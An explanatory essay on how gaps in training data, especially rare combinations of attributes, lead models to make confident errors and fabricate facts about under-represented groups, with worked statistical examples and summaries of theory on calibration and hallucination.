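# Gaps in training data as a cause of fabricated and confidently wrong AI outputs about under-represented groups

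## What a gap in training data is, and what counts as fabrication

A machine-learning model's training data are the examples it learns from. A gap in that data is a kind of case with few or no examples. Many gaps concern combinations of characteristics. A collection of medical records may include thousands of women, thousands of people over 65 and thousands of rural residents, yet hardly any rural women over 65. A model trained on those records will still return a prediction for such a woman, and it may assign a high probability to a wrong one. A chatbot whose training text hardly mentions people like her may state invented facts about them as fluently as true ones.

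Researchers often blame the gap for such errors. That explanation makes three claims that each need their own evidence: the group is rare in the data, the model errs more often on the group, and the rarity caused the errors. These claims are easy to conflate, as research on classifying gender from photographs shows. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) describes a test of three commercial programs, which were all much less accurate on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned women or on men. Widely used public collections of face photographs also contain more lighter-skinned people. The errors could therefore be measured, and it was plausible that darker-skinned women were rare in the training data. But the companies may have trained their programs on other photographs, and the claim that rarity caused the errors was a conjecture.

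### Attribute combinations and coverage

An attribute combination is a set of values held together, such as female, over 65 and rural. It is also called a cell, after the cells of a table, and the people or cases that share it form a subgroup. Asudeh, Jin and Jagadish (2018), in *Assessing and Remedying Coverage for a Given Dataset*, gave the idea a formal definition. They write a combination as a pattern P, which fixes the values of some attributes and leaves the others open. With four yes/no attributes, the pattern X1X0 requires a 1 in second place and a 0 in fourth place, so the record 1100 matches it and the record 1010 does not. The coverage of P in a dataset D is the number of matching records:

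cov(P, D) = number of records in D that match P

The analyst chooses a minimum, τ, and P is a coverage gap if cov(P, D) is below τ. Asudeh and his co-authors cite a rule of thumb of about 30 records, and older advice that survey researchers collect 20 to 50 for each minor subgroup. They found similar numbers adequate in their own experiments, but an image classifier or a language model may need a different number.

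Coverage is an absolute count of the examples from each group. *Representation Bias in Data* (Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues, 2021) contrasts it with a measure that compares the sizes of groups. A dataset of 1,000 people needs 445 women to have at least 0.8 women for every man, but only 100 women to meet a coverage minimum of 100 for each sex. Some combinations of attributes, such as pregnant men, ought to have no examples, so a person who knows the subject has to decide which gaps matter.

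The number of matching records falls quickly as minority attributes are combined. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, its attributes are independent, and the minority value of each attribute has a 10% share. On average, 1,000 records will have one given minority value, 100 will have two, 10 will have three, 1 will have four, and 0.1 will have five. About 37% of datasets of this size would contain no record with all four values, and about 90% would contain none with all five.

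Real attributes are seldom independent, and dependence between them can leave a cell empty much sooner. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 records, in which half the people are women and half are over 65. It is balanced on each attribute, but if all the women are 65 or younger and all the men are over 65, it contains no older women.

Collections of photographs show the same thinning in practice. FairFace is a set of face images whose makers aimed for balance across race, age and gender. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) counted its 86,744 training images by all 126 combinations of the three. An even spread would give about 688 images for each combination. The actual counts range from 2,972 images of white women in their twenties to 22 of Middle Eastern women over 70. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in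 Image Captioning* (2021) reports that only 226 of 15,762 captioned photographs, or 1.4%, show darker-skinned women. Darker-skinned people appear in 7.0% of the photographs, and 20.6% of those show women, compared with 25.7% of the photographs of lighter-skinned people.

When a dataset has enough attributes, some combinations of them will inevitably have no records. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) describes a census dataset for Hawaii and Maine, with 14 attributes, that has over 400,000 times more possible subgroups than records. A gap alone is therefore weak evidence of a problem. Most gaps in such a dataset concern people no model will ever be used on, or people whose outcomes a model can predict well from data on others.

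### Three origins of a gap

The group may be rare in the population. Suresh and Guttag (2019) point out in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a group that makes up 5% of the population will make up about 5% of a perfect random sample, and a model may still be less reliable for that group. Someone has to collect extra examples of the group on purpose, because drawing a fairer sample does not help here.

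Data collection may also miss people who could have been included. Suresh and Guttag give the example of smartphone app data, which under-represents older and poorer people because fewer of them own smartphones. Hospital data on a disease may include only the patients whom a doctor thought ill enough to send for tests. About 45% of the images in ImageNet, a standard dataset for training image classifiers, came from the United States. Only 1% came from China and 2.1% from India, far below their shares of the world's population.

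Cleaning can remove examples that were successfully collected. Developers of large models filter text and images from the web to remove junk and offensive material. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) examined a filter that uses CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits its image, to keep the best-matching 30% of image-caption pairs. Among about 11,000 images with a single face, male faces outnumbered female faces by 42.1% before filtering and by 63.9% after it. Women in their sixties passed the filter less often than men of the same age, but among the youngest faces, boys passed less often than girls. The exact figures may be somewhat inaccurate because a commercial program guessed each face's gender and age, and such programs make more mistakes on some groups than on others.

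Which people lose the most mentions when training data is cleaned depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, applied seven filters to samples of web text and counted the mentions of named people that each removed. A word list whose most frequent matches were sexual terms removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A filter for writing quality removed more of the mentions of Western men (44.6%) than of Western women (33.1%). Rare facts about any subject can disappear in the same way. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) built a test of rarely seen facts by searching the documents that data filtering normally throws away.

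Faulty collection and selective cleaning are both forms of sampling bias because they make some cases less likely to enter the dataset than their share of the target population warrants. A gap is not sampling bias if the group is simply rare in that population. A representative sample would still contain few examples of the group, but people often expect it to fix the gap because they call all thin coverage "biased data".

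### The white dog

When a model meets a combination that its training data doesn't cover, it has to extrapolate, or predict from examples of other combinations. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of how this can fail. A classifier learns to tell cats from dogs using images of black dogs, white cats and brown cats. It could use nose shape or whiskers, but colour alone separates the two species perfectly in these images, so it may learn to rely on colour. If it does, it will label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

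The training data contain many dogs and many white animals, but no white dogs. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) explains more generally that unrepresentative data can create a correlation between two characteristics that does not hold in the world. The white dog example is a thought experiment, but Lakkaraju and colleagues tested a real version. From 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs, they selected a training set in which all the dogs were black and none of the cats were. They then looked for dogs that the trained classifier labelled as cats with a confidence above 0.65, and found such errors among white chihuahuas and brown dogs.

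Lakkaraju and colleagues call an error an unknown unknown when the model is wrong but highly confident, so nothing in its output flags the mistake. A known unknown is an error made with low confidence, which a user can catch by sending low-confidence cases to a person. That check misses unknown unknowns, so they devised a separate method to search for them.

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be confidently wrong about every member of a small group. A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) treats calibration as the property that lets a user read a model's probabilities as accurate confidences, but it is an average over many cases. For example, a classifier might label 10,000 photographs, 100 of which show white dogs, with 99% confidence in each label. If it mislabels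 every white dog and gets everything else right, 99% of its answers are correct, so it is perfectly calibrated overall.

### Confident errors and fabrications

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels. It makes a confident error when it assigns a high probability to the wrong label, and anyone who knows the true label can check it. A generative model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, composes its answer, so it can produce names, dates and titles that don't come from a fixed list. Fabrication is content that a generative model invents and presents as fact. For example, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

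Most papers call this hallucination, but they disagree on what the word covers. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) applies it to any inaccurate modelling of the world that a user can observe, including a summary that contradicts its source text. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) proposes restricting it to confident errors, meaning wrong answers that express no doubt. This excludes "I don't know" and wrong guesses that the model marks as guesses. The paper's audit of conference papers on the subject found that only 35% defined the term as a confident or plausible error. An earlier survey it cites found that about 40% of researchers preferred the word "fabrication".

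Kim and colleagues also propose testing a model by asking it the same question in about ten different wordings, without adding hints. If any wording produces the right answer, then barring a lucky guess, the model had access to the fact, and its absence from the training data cannot explain wrong answers to the other wordings. If every wording produces a confident wrong answer, the fact may be missing from the data or the model may have learned it too weakly to retrieve, and the test cannot distinguish between the two. The test also tends to overstate how much the model lacks, because another wording might have worked.

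A proven gap in the training data explains why a model doesn't know a person's birthday, but not why it gives one anyway. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of this guessing to how models are scored. Most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who tune their models to do well on those tests end up rewarding guesses.

### Rare subjects and rare sources

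A group can be rare as the subject of a question or as the source of the input. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reviews examples of both. Language models accurately rank American holidays by popularity but do much worse on festivals in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia, and they invent material when asked about local statutes or rarely cited cases. In these examples the subject is rare, so anyone who asks will get the same poor answer.

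In other cases the question is ordinary, but the person asking is not typical of the training data. Badhe and colleagues cite tests in which models fail on reasoning problems in African American Vernacular English that they solve in standard English. Models also do worse on messages in Indian languages when the writer uses the Latin alphabet, even when they appear to understand what the writer wants. Asudeh and colleagues recall similar failures in cameras, where a Nikon feature classified many East Asian people's open eyes as closed and HP webcams failed to detect Black faces.

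The distinction affects both the harm a gap causes and how it can be fixed. A gap about a subject is a lack of facts, which a model may get around if it can look them up. Reference works can't fill a gap in sources, which is a lack of examples of a kind of voice, face or spelling.

### The causal question

Adding more examples of a subgroup to a model's training data, with everything else unchanged, does not always reduce the model's errors on that subgroup. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a story about an engineer whose smile detector misses more smiles on women than on men. She adds photographs of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a program that rates job candidates and rates women too low. He also adds records of women, but nothing changes, because the program learns from human ratings that are unfair to women, including the ratings in the new records.

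A data audit, a systematic check of a dataset for missing, thin or faulty parts, can establish that a combination is rare, but not that the rarity does any harm. Algorithms can count the combinations efficiently. Field observation can show that a released system serves some people worse, and by how much. It seldom settles the cause, because outsiders can rarely inspect the training data; Stranisci and Hardmeier found that most developers no longer publish even their filtering methods. Theoretical work can derive the conditions under which a gap must lead to errors, but the result is only as reliable as the assumptions about the data and the model.

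Experiments come closest to answering the causal question, because the researcher changes only the number of examples. They also show that the effect of removing examples depends on the task. Shahbazi and colleagues describe an experiment in which classifiers had to decide whether a point lay inside the outline of a cat. When the experimenters removed the training points around an ear, the classifiers wrongly labelled 54% of the cat's points in that region as outside the cat, compared with fewer than 5% over the whole picture. Removing a patch far from the outline made little difference.

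*Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning* (Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky, 2022) reports a similar split with census records. The researchers trained a model on one group at a time, always with the same number of people, and tested it on Black women, using a score on which 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. When predicting income, the model scored 75 after training on Black women and 76 after training on white men. When predicting whether a person had a long commute, it scored 67 after training on Black women and 59 after training on white men. Leaving Black women out of the training data would therefore have made predictions about them a good deal worse for commute time, but little worse for income.

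## Theory: how a predictor fills in a combination it has not seen

Suppose a hospital wants to predict the risk of a complication from two yes/no attributes, A (over 65) and B (rural). A standard model for this task, logistic regression, works with the logit of the risk p, which is the logarithm of the odds: logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)). The logit is 0 when the risk is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. With an interaction between the two attributes, the model is

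logit p = b0 + b1A + b2B + b3AB

where A and B are 1 for patients who have the attribute and 0 for those who don't. Patients with neither attribute determine b0. Patients with only A then determine b1, and patients with only B determine b2. Only patients with both attributes can determine b3, because AB is 0 for everyone else.

If the training data contain no older rural patients, b3 multiplies 0 in every record. Changing b3 then does not affect how well the model fits, so the predicted risk for older rural patients could be anything from 0% to 100%. Statisticians call such a coefficient unidentified, and adding more records from the other three cells will not identify it.

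### A worked example

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 records for each of the three observed cells. The complication rate is 10% among patients with neither attribute, 30% among those with A alone and 30% among those with B alone. An analyst who leaves out the interaction term is in effect setting b3 to 0. The model then adds up the two separate effects:

- The logit of 10% is −2.197 and the logit of 30% is −0.847, so each attribute adds 1.350.
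- For both attributes, the logit is −2.197 + 1.350 + 1.350 = 0.503, which is a risk of 62%.

The model also gives a margin of error. Each observed logit has a variance of about 1 / (1,000 × p × (1 − p)). The three variances add up to 0.0206, so the 95% interval is 55.5% to 68.7%.

Now suppose the true risk for older rural patients is 10%, perhaps because a visiting nurse checks on all of them. The true b3 is then −2.70, the prediction is 52 percentage points too high, and the whole interval lies far above the true risk. The interval accounts for chance variation in the 3,000 records, but it is calculated with b3 set to 0. With 100,000 records in each observed cell, it would narrow to between 61.6% and 63.0%, but the prediction would still be about 52 points too high.

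### How the choice of model decides the answer

Leaving out the interaction is not a neutral default, because "no interaction" means something different on each scale of measurement. All the models below reproduce the three observed rates, but their predictions for the empty cell range from 21% to 90%.

| Model | How it fills the empty cell | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Adds effects on the risk itself | 10% plus 20 points plus 20 points | 50% |
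| Adds effects on the logit | As in the worked example | 62% |
| Multiplies risks | 10% × 3 × 3 | 90% |
| Decision tree | Treats the patient like others with A, none of whom have B | 30% |
| Logistic regression with an interaction, a slight penalty and attributes coded −1 and +1 | Chooses the smallest coefficients that fit | 21% |

The last row shows the effect of regularisation, a penalty on large coefficients that analysts add to make a model more stable. When the attributes are coded 0 and 1, even a tiny penalty sets b3 to exactly 0, because b3 adds to the penalty without improving the fit, and the prediction is 62%. When the same patients' attributes are coded −1 and +1, the product AB is no longer 0 in the observed cells. The smallest coefficients that fit are then 0.225 for each attribute and −0.45 for the interaction, and the prediction drops to 21%.

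The same ambiguity arises in neural networks, and training resolves it without anyone choosing a value for b3. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied networks whose inputs are all −1 or +1. Suppose no training example has −1 for both of the first two inputs. The expression (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is then 0 for every training example, so a network can add any multiple of it to the correct function and still fit the data perfectly.

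They proved that one simplified type of network, in which training adjusts only the last layer, tends towards the fit of lowest degree as the network and the number of inputs grow. Such a fit replaces products of inputs with sums wherever the data allow it, because this network needs much larger weights to represent a product. In their experiments, transformers, the type of network behind most language models, showed a similar tendency. One target was the product of two inputs, x0 and x1, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. Without any examples in which both inputs were −1, the transformers learned something very close to x0 + x1 − 1. This matches the product for the three combinations in the training data, but gives −3 instead of +1 for the missing one.

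Such a fit can reverse an answer. For example, a predictor might learn the majority vote of three people from training data in which the first two never both vote no. If those two do vote no and the third votes yes, the lowest-degree fit returns "yes", although the majority voted no.

Abbe and colleagues found that this preference was weaker in some architectures and at very high learning rates. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the theory to inputs that can take more than two values and gives an example in which the preference does not hold.

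### When extrapolation succeeds

If the true risk for older rural patients is 60%, the model that adds effects on the logit is only 2 points off with its prediction of 62%, and its interval contains the true risk. But the 3,000 training records would be the same if the true risk were 10%, so the hospital needs outside knowledge or new records from the missing cell to find out which risk is correct.

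Drug research faces this problem on a large scale, because laboratories can test far more single drugs than combinations. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (*Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, 2026) trained models on single-drug tests of cancer cells and then predicted the effects of drug pairs. On one collection of tests, a neural network that only added up separate effects did best, with an average squared error of 0.73 against 0.82 for their method, which allows interactions. On another collection, their method did far better, with an error of 1.05 against 1.68.

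Their method can recover an interaction from single-drug tests only by making further assumptions, including that random variation acts on the outcome through the same curve as the drug doses. A random push in a single-drug test then acts like a dose of a second drug, so the spread of the results reveals more of the curve. This doesn't help with a yes/no outcome such as the hospital's complication, because the risk alone determines how much such an outcome varies.

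Extrapolation can work from very few examples when its assumptions hold. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) considers image models that represent a combination, such as a red square, as the sum of a part for "red" and a part for "square". It proves that such a model needs examples of each colour and each shape in only two combinations to get all the others right. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, that is 200 combinations out of 10,000. In the paper's experiments, a network learned to represent images this way only if its training data included varied enough combinations, and more images of the same combinations did not help.

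That proof concerns recognising the attributes. A model that correctly recognises a patient as old and rural still has to predict the complication, and the risk may depend on how age and rural residence interact. Some facts follow no pattern that a model could extend. For example, a person's birthday can't be worked out from other people's birthdays.

### Thin combinations and shrinkage

Many coverage gaps contain a few cases rather than none. Suppose the hospital finds ten older rural patients, well below the rule of thumb of about 30, and their true risk is 10%. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten had the complication, which would suggest a risk of 0%. If one of them did, a model with an interaction term would correctly estimate the risk at 10%, but with a 95% interval from about 1% to 47%.

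Analysts often deal with this by shrinkage, which pulls the estimate for a small subgroup towards the pattern in the rest of the data. A simple version is

estimate = (n × subgroup's rate + k × pattern's prediction) / (n + k)

where n is the number of records from the subgroup and k sets the strength of the pull. With k = 20, the pattern counts as much as 20 extra records. Penalties on coefficients have a similar effect, although the weights are not so easy to see.

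Shrinkage reduces variance because chance events among ten people move the estimate less. If the true risk is 60%, an estimate from the ten records alone has a typical (root mean square) error of 15.5 percentage points. Pulling the estimate towards the pattern's 62% with k = 20 cuts this error to 5.4 points.

Shrinkage biases the estimate when the subgroup doesn't follow the pattern. If the true risk is 10%, the typical error is 9.5 points with the ten records alone and 35 points with shrinkage. The average estimate with shrinkage is 45%, more than four times the true risk. In general, shrinkage of this strength reduces the error only if the pattern's prediction is within about 1.4 standard errors of the true risk, using the standard error of the ten-record estimate.

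The bias shrinks as records are added. With 100 older rural patients the average estimate would be about 19%, and with 1,000 it would be 11%. A rare subgroup can therefore get worse predictions than a common one even when the model includes the right interaction and the records are accurate. Rarity causes the error here, but only because the subgroup differs from the pattern.

Census data contain examples of both outcomes. Wang and colleagues trained a model on the mix of Black men and white women that gave the best predictions for Black women, then replaced some of those records with records of Black women. This hardly improved predictions of who had public health insurance, so the original records already contained most of the useful pattern. It did improve predictions of who had a long commute, although the results were somewhat noisy. They also found that training a model with the most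 detailed ethnic labels did not always give the fairest results for those detailed groups. One possible reason is that a model can overfit a small group by learning the quirks of a few records. Pooling those records with records from a similar group may therefore improve results for the small group.

### Why confidence can rise far from the data

The arguments so far explain wrong predictions. A separate line of theory explains why neural networks can be very confident about unfamiliar inputs. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a classifier of this type becomes almost certain of some class if an input moves far enough from the origin in almost any direction.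 The proof has four steps:

1. Each ReLU is either on or off for a given input. While the pattern of on and off units stays the same, the whole network is a linear function plus a constant. There are finitely many patterns, so the network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides and applies one such function in each.
2. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, so that it moves outward along a straight line. The regions are convex, which means that a straight line can't leave one and come back to it. The line must therefore end up in a single region and stay there.
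3. In that last region, the score for each class is a straight-line function of α. Unless two classes have exactly the same slope, one class has the steepest, and its lead over every other class grows without limit.
4. The network turns scores into probabilities with the softmax function, under which the leading class has probability 1 / (1 + the sum of e^(−lead) over the other classes). As the leads grow, this approaches 1.

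For example, with two classes and a lead of 0.5α, the confidence is 73% at α = 2, 99.3% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 20. The proof does not depend on whether the leading class is correct. It mainly requires that no two classes have the same linear function in a region, which is almost always true of a trained network.

Hein and colleagues tested the result by multiplying the pixel values in images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident. The typical multiplier was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on photographs. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range. When the researchers forced the values back into that range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

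The theorem is narrower than people sometimes assume. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) points out that it describes what a ReLU network can represent, while a related result, that such networks become linear in every outward direction, depends on an analysis of how training proceeds. The theorem also doesn't cover the many networks that include layer normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the network to a standard size. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) that one such step keeps the average output of an extremely wide trained network within fixed limits for any input.

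Ziomek and colleagues stress that limiting a network's output does not make it correct. They trained networks to estimate age from photographs of people in four ethnic categories and tested them on a fifth. Layer normalisation improved the results for the fifth category, but the best network still explained only 47% of the variation in age, compared with 68% in the four categories used in training. A limited output can also be very confident, since a lead of 10 in raw score between two classes already gives a confidence of 99.995%.

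There is also evidence that models are often less confident on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to drift towards the best single answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training data, so the prediction is usually far from certain. For the hospital, it would be the overall complication rate of 23%. The paper traced the drift to the later layers, where unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals and the network's built-in constants therefore dominated the output. Exceptions included images deliberately altered to fool the network.

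These findings are compatible with the theorem because Hein and colleagues made the inputs larger without limit, whereas Kang and colleagues used inputs that were unfamiliar but not extreme in size, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches.

### A rare combination is often close to common ones

The theorem concerns distance in the space of inputs, and a missing combination need not be far from the training data in that space. An older rural patient differs by one attribute from an older urban patient and by one from a younger rural patient, and the hospital has 1,000 records of each of those two groups. Multiplying every value in a patient's record by 20 would move it far away, but the result would not describe a real patient. The white dog that a classifier mistakes for a cat is also close to the images the classifier was trained on.

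A model can be confidently wrong about such a combination even when it is not far from the training data. Suppose the complication rates for A alone and B alone were 70% instead of 30%, with the rate for neither still at 10%. Logistic regression without an interaction would predict a 98% risk for patients with both. If the true risk was 10%, the model would be almost certain of the wrong outcome, because it adds two strong effects that in reality cancel out.

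Familiar features may keep a predictor's confidence high. The digit classifier that Hein and colleagues tested had an average confidence of 99% on digits, 82% on handwritten letters, 65% on pictures of clothing and 46% on noise. Of the three non-digit inputs, letters look the most like digits, and the network was most confident about them, although every label it could give them was wrong. This pattern did not hold for a network trained on photographs of ten kinds of object, which was more confident about noise (83%) than about photographs of other objects (76%).

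### Limiting confidence far from the data

One way to prevent extreme confidence far from the data is to train the network to be unsure about noise. Hein and colleagues searched around each noise image for the version that made the network most confident, then trained the network to give every class the same probability on that version. The digit classifier's average confidence on noise fell from 46% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes. The method helped less with recognizable images. The digit classifier's average confidence on letters fell only from 82% to 75%, and the photograph classifier's confidence about other objects did not change.

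Another approach is Bayesian. Ordinary training settles on one value for each weight in the network, while a Bayesian method keeps a range of plausible values and averages over them. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed this for classifiers with two classes. In their approximation, the averaged logit is

z = f / √(1 + (π/8)v)

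where f is the ordinary logit and v is its variance across the plausible weights. Far from the data, f grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square. The two effects balance, so z levels off and the confidence stays below a limit that is less than 100%. Applying the method to the last layer alone is enough.

The limit may still be high. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows that other common measures of uncertainty, including several that combine multiple ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values far from the data. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig add infinitely many ReLU features to the model, using a formula that makes this practical. The variance then grows with the cube of distance, so z falls towards 0 and the confidence towards 50%.

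In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2024), Rashid, Hacker and colleagues instead add an extra class that means "none of the above". Its score depends on the squares of the network's internal signals, while the ordinary scores grow only in proportion to those signals, so the extra class scores highest far enough from the training data. They treat unfamiliar inputs close to the data as a separate problem and address it by training the extra class on examples from another dataset.

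These guarantees do little to help the hospital. The Bayesian adjustment never moves a prediction across the 50% line, so it can't correct a wrong label. It would also leave the prediction for patients with both attributes at about 98%, because the variance v there is only 0.0206. The variance is this small because thousands of records determine b0, b1 and b2 precisely.

To express the real uncertainty, the analyst has to include b3 in the model and state in advance how large it might be. In the original example, with risks of 10%, 30% and 30%, suppose the analyst gives b3 a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The analyst is then 95% sure that the interaction multiplies the odds by between one-seventh and seven. The interval for older rural patients widens from 55.5–68.7% to 19–92%. Nearly all of that width comes from the analyst's assumption, and the interval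 still excludes the true risk of 10%. A standard deviation of 1.5 would make the interval wide enough to include it, but nothing in the training data favors 1.5 over 1.

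## Theory: why a language model invents facts it has rarely read

The hospital's model could draw on records of similar patients, but a language model can't infer a person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. If the date never appears in the training text, a guess will be right only about once in 365 attempts. The theory of fabrication starts from how often a model will be asked about facts missing from its training text, which statisticians can estimate from the training data alone.

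### Missing mass and the Good-Turing estimate

Suppose a source, such as the world's obituaries and biographies, keeps producing statements of people's birthdays, and a developer collects N of them at random. The missing mass is the probability that the next statement from the source gives a birthday that isn't in the collection. Nobody can count the missing facts directly, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their probability, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good-Turing estimate is the singleton rate, the share of collected statements whose fact appears exactly once:

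sr = number of facts that appear exactly once / N

This works because the singleton rate is the share of statements whose fact appears in none of the other N − 1. The next statement from the source should therefore contain a new fact about as often.

If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, meaning that the birthday appears only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A base model has finished pretraining, in which it learns to predict a large body of text, but has had no further tuning. The singleton rate estimates how often birthdays the model has never read come up. A model could memorise every singleton and still get those unread birthdays wrong, so the singletons are not themselves the predicted errors. The 20% is a share of statements rather than people, so Einstein's birthday, which is stated many times,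 counts for more than that of someone with a single obituary.

### A lower limit on fabrication

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala turned this estimate into a theorem. It rests on four main assumptions:

- The training documents are independent random draws from an unchanging source, and each states at most one fact.
- Everything in the source is true.
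- False statements vastly outnumber true ones.
- Facts follow no pattern, so every statement absent from the training data is equally likely to be true.

The theorem also needs a definition of calibration for a model that produces statements instead of labels. Group together all the statements to which the model gives about the same probability. The model is calibrated if it produces statements from each group as often as the source does. Miscalibration is the total mismatch, on a scale from 0 to 1. With a probability of at least 99%,

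fabrication rate ≥ sr − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements / false statements) − 7/√N

A calibrated model has to produce statements absent from its training data about as often as the source of that data does, a frequency called the missing mass. The model cannot distinguish the few true statements of this kind from the many false ones, so nearly all those it produces are false.

The last term allows for chance and is only 0.7 percentage points for a million documents. The term before it is negligible for facts with a huge number of false variants, such as who ate what for lunch, where and why. But each person has one true birthday and only 364 false ones, so for birthdays the term is 300/364, or 82 percentage points. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about birthdays at a singleton rate of 20%.

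### Asking whether an output is valid

In 2025, Kalai and colleagues reached a more general result by linking generation to classification. Any language model can serve as a classifier that sorts statements into valid ones and errors: it accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that a model that sorts badly must also generate errors:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

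- E is the set of plausible but erroneous statements, V is the set of valid ones, and |E| and |V| are the numbers of statements in them.
- err is the probability that a statement generated by the model belongs to E.
- err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the classifier's error rate on a test in which half the statements come from the source and half are random picks from E. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
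- δ is a simple measure of miscalibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the accepted statements and the total that the source gives them.

For example, suppose the source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, which gives 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 erroneous ones. A model has learned 800 of the birthdays and produces each as often as the source does. It spreads the remaining 20% of its probability evenly over all 365 dates for the other 200 people. Each guess has a probability just below 1/364,000, so the classifier rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. Those 200 make up 20% of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 10%. δ is 0 because the model and the source both give the 800 learned birthdays a total probability of 80%. The bound is therefore 20% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, and the model's actual error rate is 19.9%.

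The model could avoid every error by stating only the 800 birthdays it has learned. It would then give those birthdays a total probability of 100% instead of 80%, which would raise δ to 20% and lower the bound below zero.

Pretraining works against that way out by pushing δ towards 0. If a model gave the accepted statements too much or too little total probability, multiplying their probabilities by a constant would improve its predictions, and training tends to make such easy improvements. Kalai and colleagues also cite multiple-choice tests on which OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after later tuning. However, those tests measure calibration on choices among four options, while the theory is about the probabilities of whole statements.

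For facts without a pattern, the same approach extends the 20% rule to answers to questions. For birthdays, a term of 2/364, about half a percentage point, replaces the 82 points in the older theorem. The allowance for chance is larger, at (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. That is about 12 points for a million examples and 1.5 points for 100 million. The rule holds even if the training data include examples of "I don't know", because a calibrated model says "I don't know" only about as often as the phrase appears as an answer in its training data.

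A test with very simple language models supports the general relationship. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained models on facts about films and varied the singleton rate. As it rose from 0% to 100%, the fabrication rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%. Fabrication below the singleton rate is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration also rose.

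The singleton rate cannot account for every fabrication. Language models are known for inventing references, even though the titles of real books and articles usually appear many times in training data, on authors' web pages and in catalogues and reference lists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database does. Common facts can also crowd out rarer ones that a model has read, an effect called knowledge overshadowing. An invented fact is therefore weak evidence that the true one was missing from the data.

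### Statements outside the training data

Under these assumptions, everything in the training data is true, so a model that only repeated it would never fabricate, however many gaps the data had. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, built a simpler theory on this point. They say a model innovates if it puts any probability on statements outside its training data, so a model can't fabricate without innovating.

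They proved that the converse almost always holds. Let |U| be the number of statements absent from the data, and K the largest possible number of true statements. At most K of the absent statements are true, and each is equally likely to be true, so any particular one has at most a K/|U| chance of being true. If a model gives some probability to even one of them, the chance that it sometimes fabricates is therefore at least 1 − K/|U|.

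Das and Srivastava also derived a rate. For a chosen risk of failure r, with a probability of at least 1 − r,

fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(r|U|))

where the innovation rate is the total probability that the model puts on absent statements. If K/|U| is one in a million and r is 1%, at least 99.99% of that probability goes to false statements. This is true whether or not the model is calibrated. More training data will not help unless the model also innovates less.

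A data gap leads to fabrication when matching the source requires a model to produce statements that its training data don't contain. A badly calibrated model may produce far more of these statements than the missing mass requires, including on subjects that its training data cover well.

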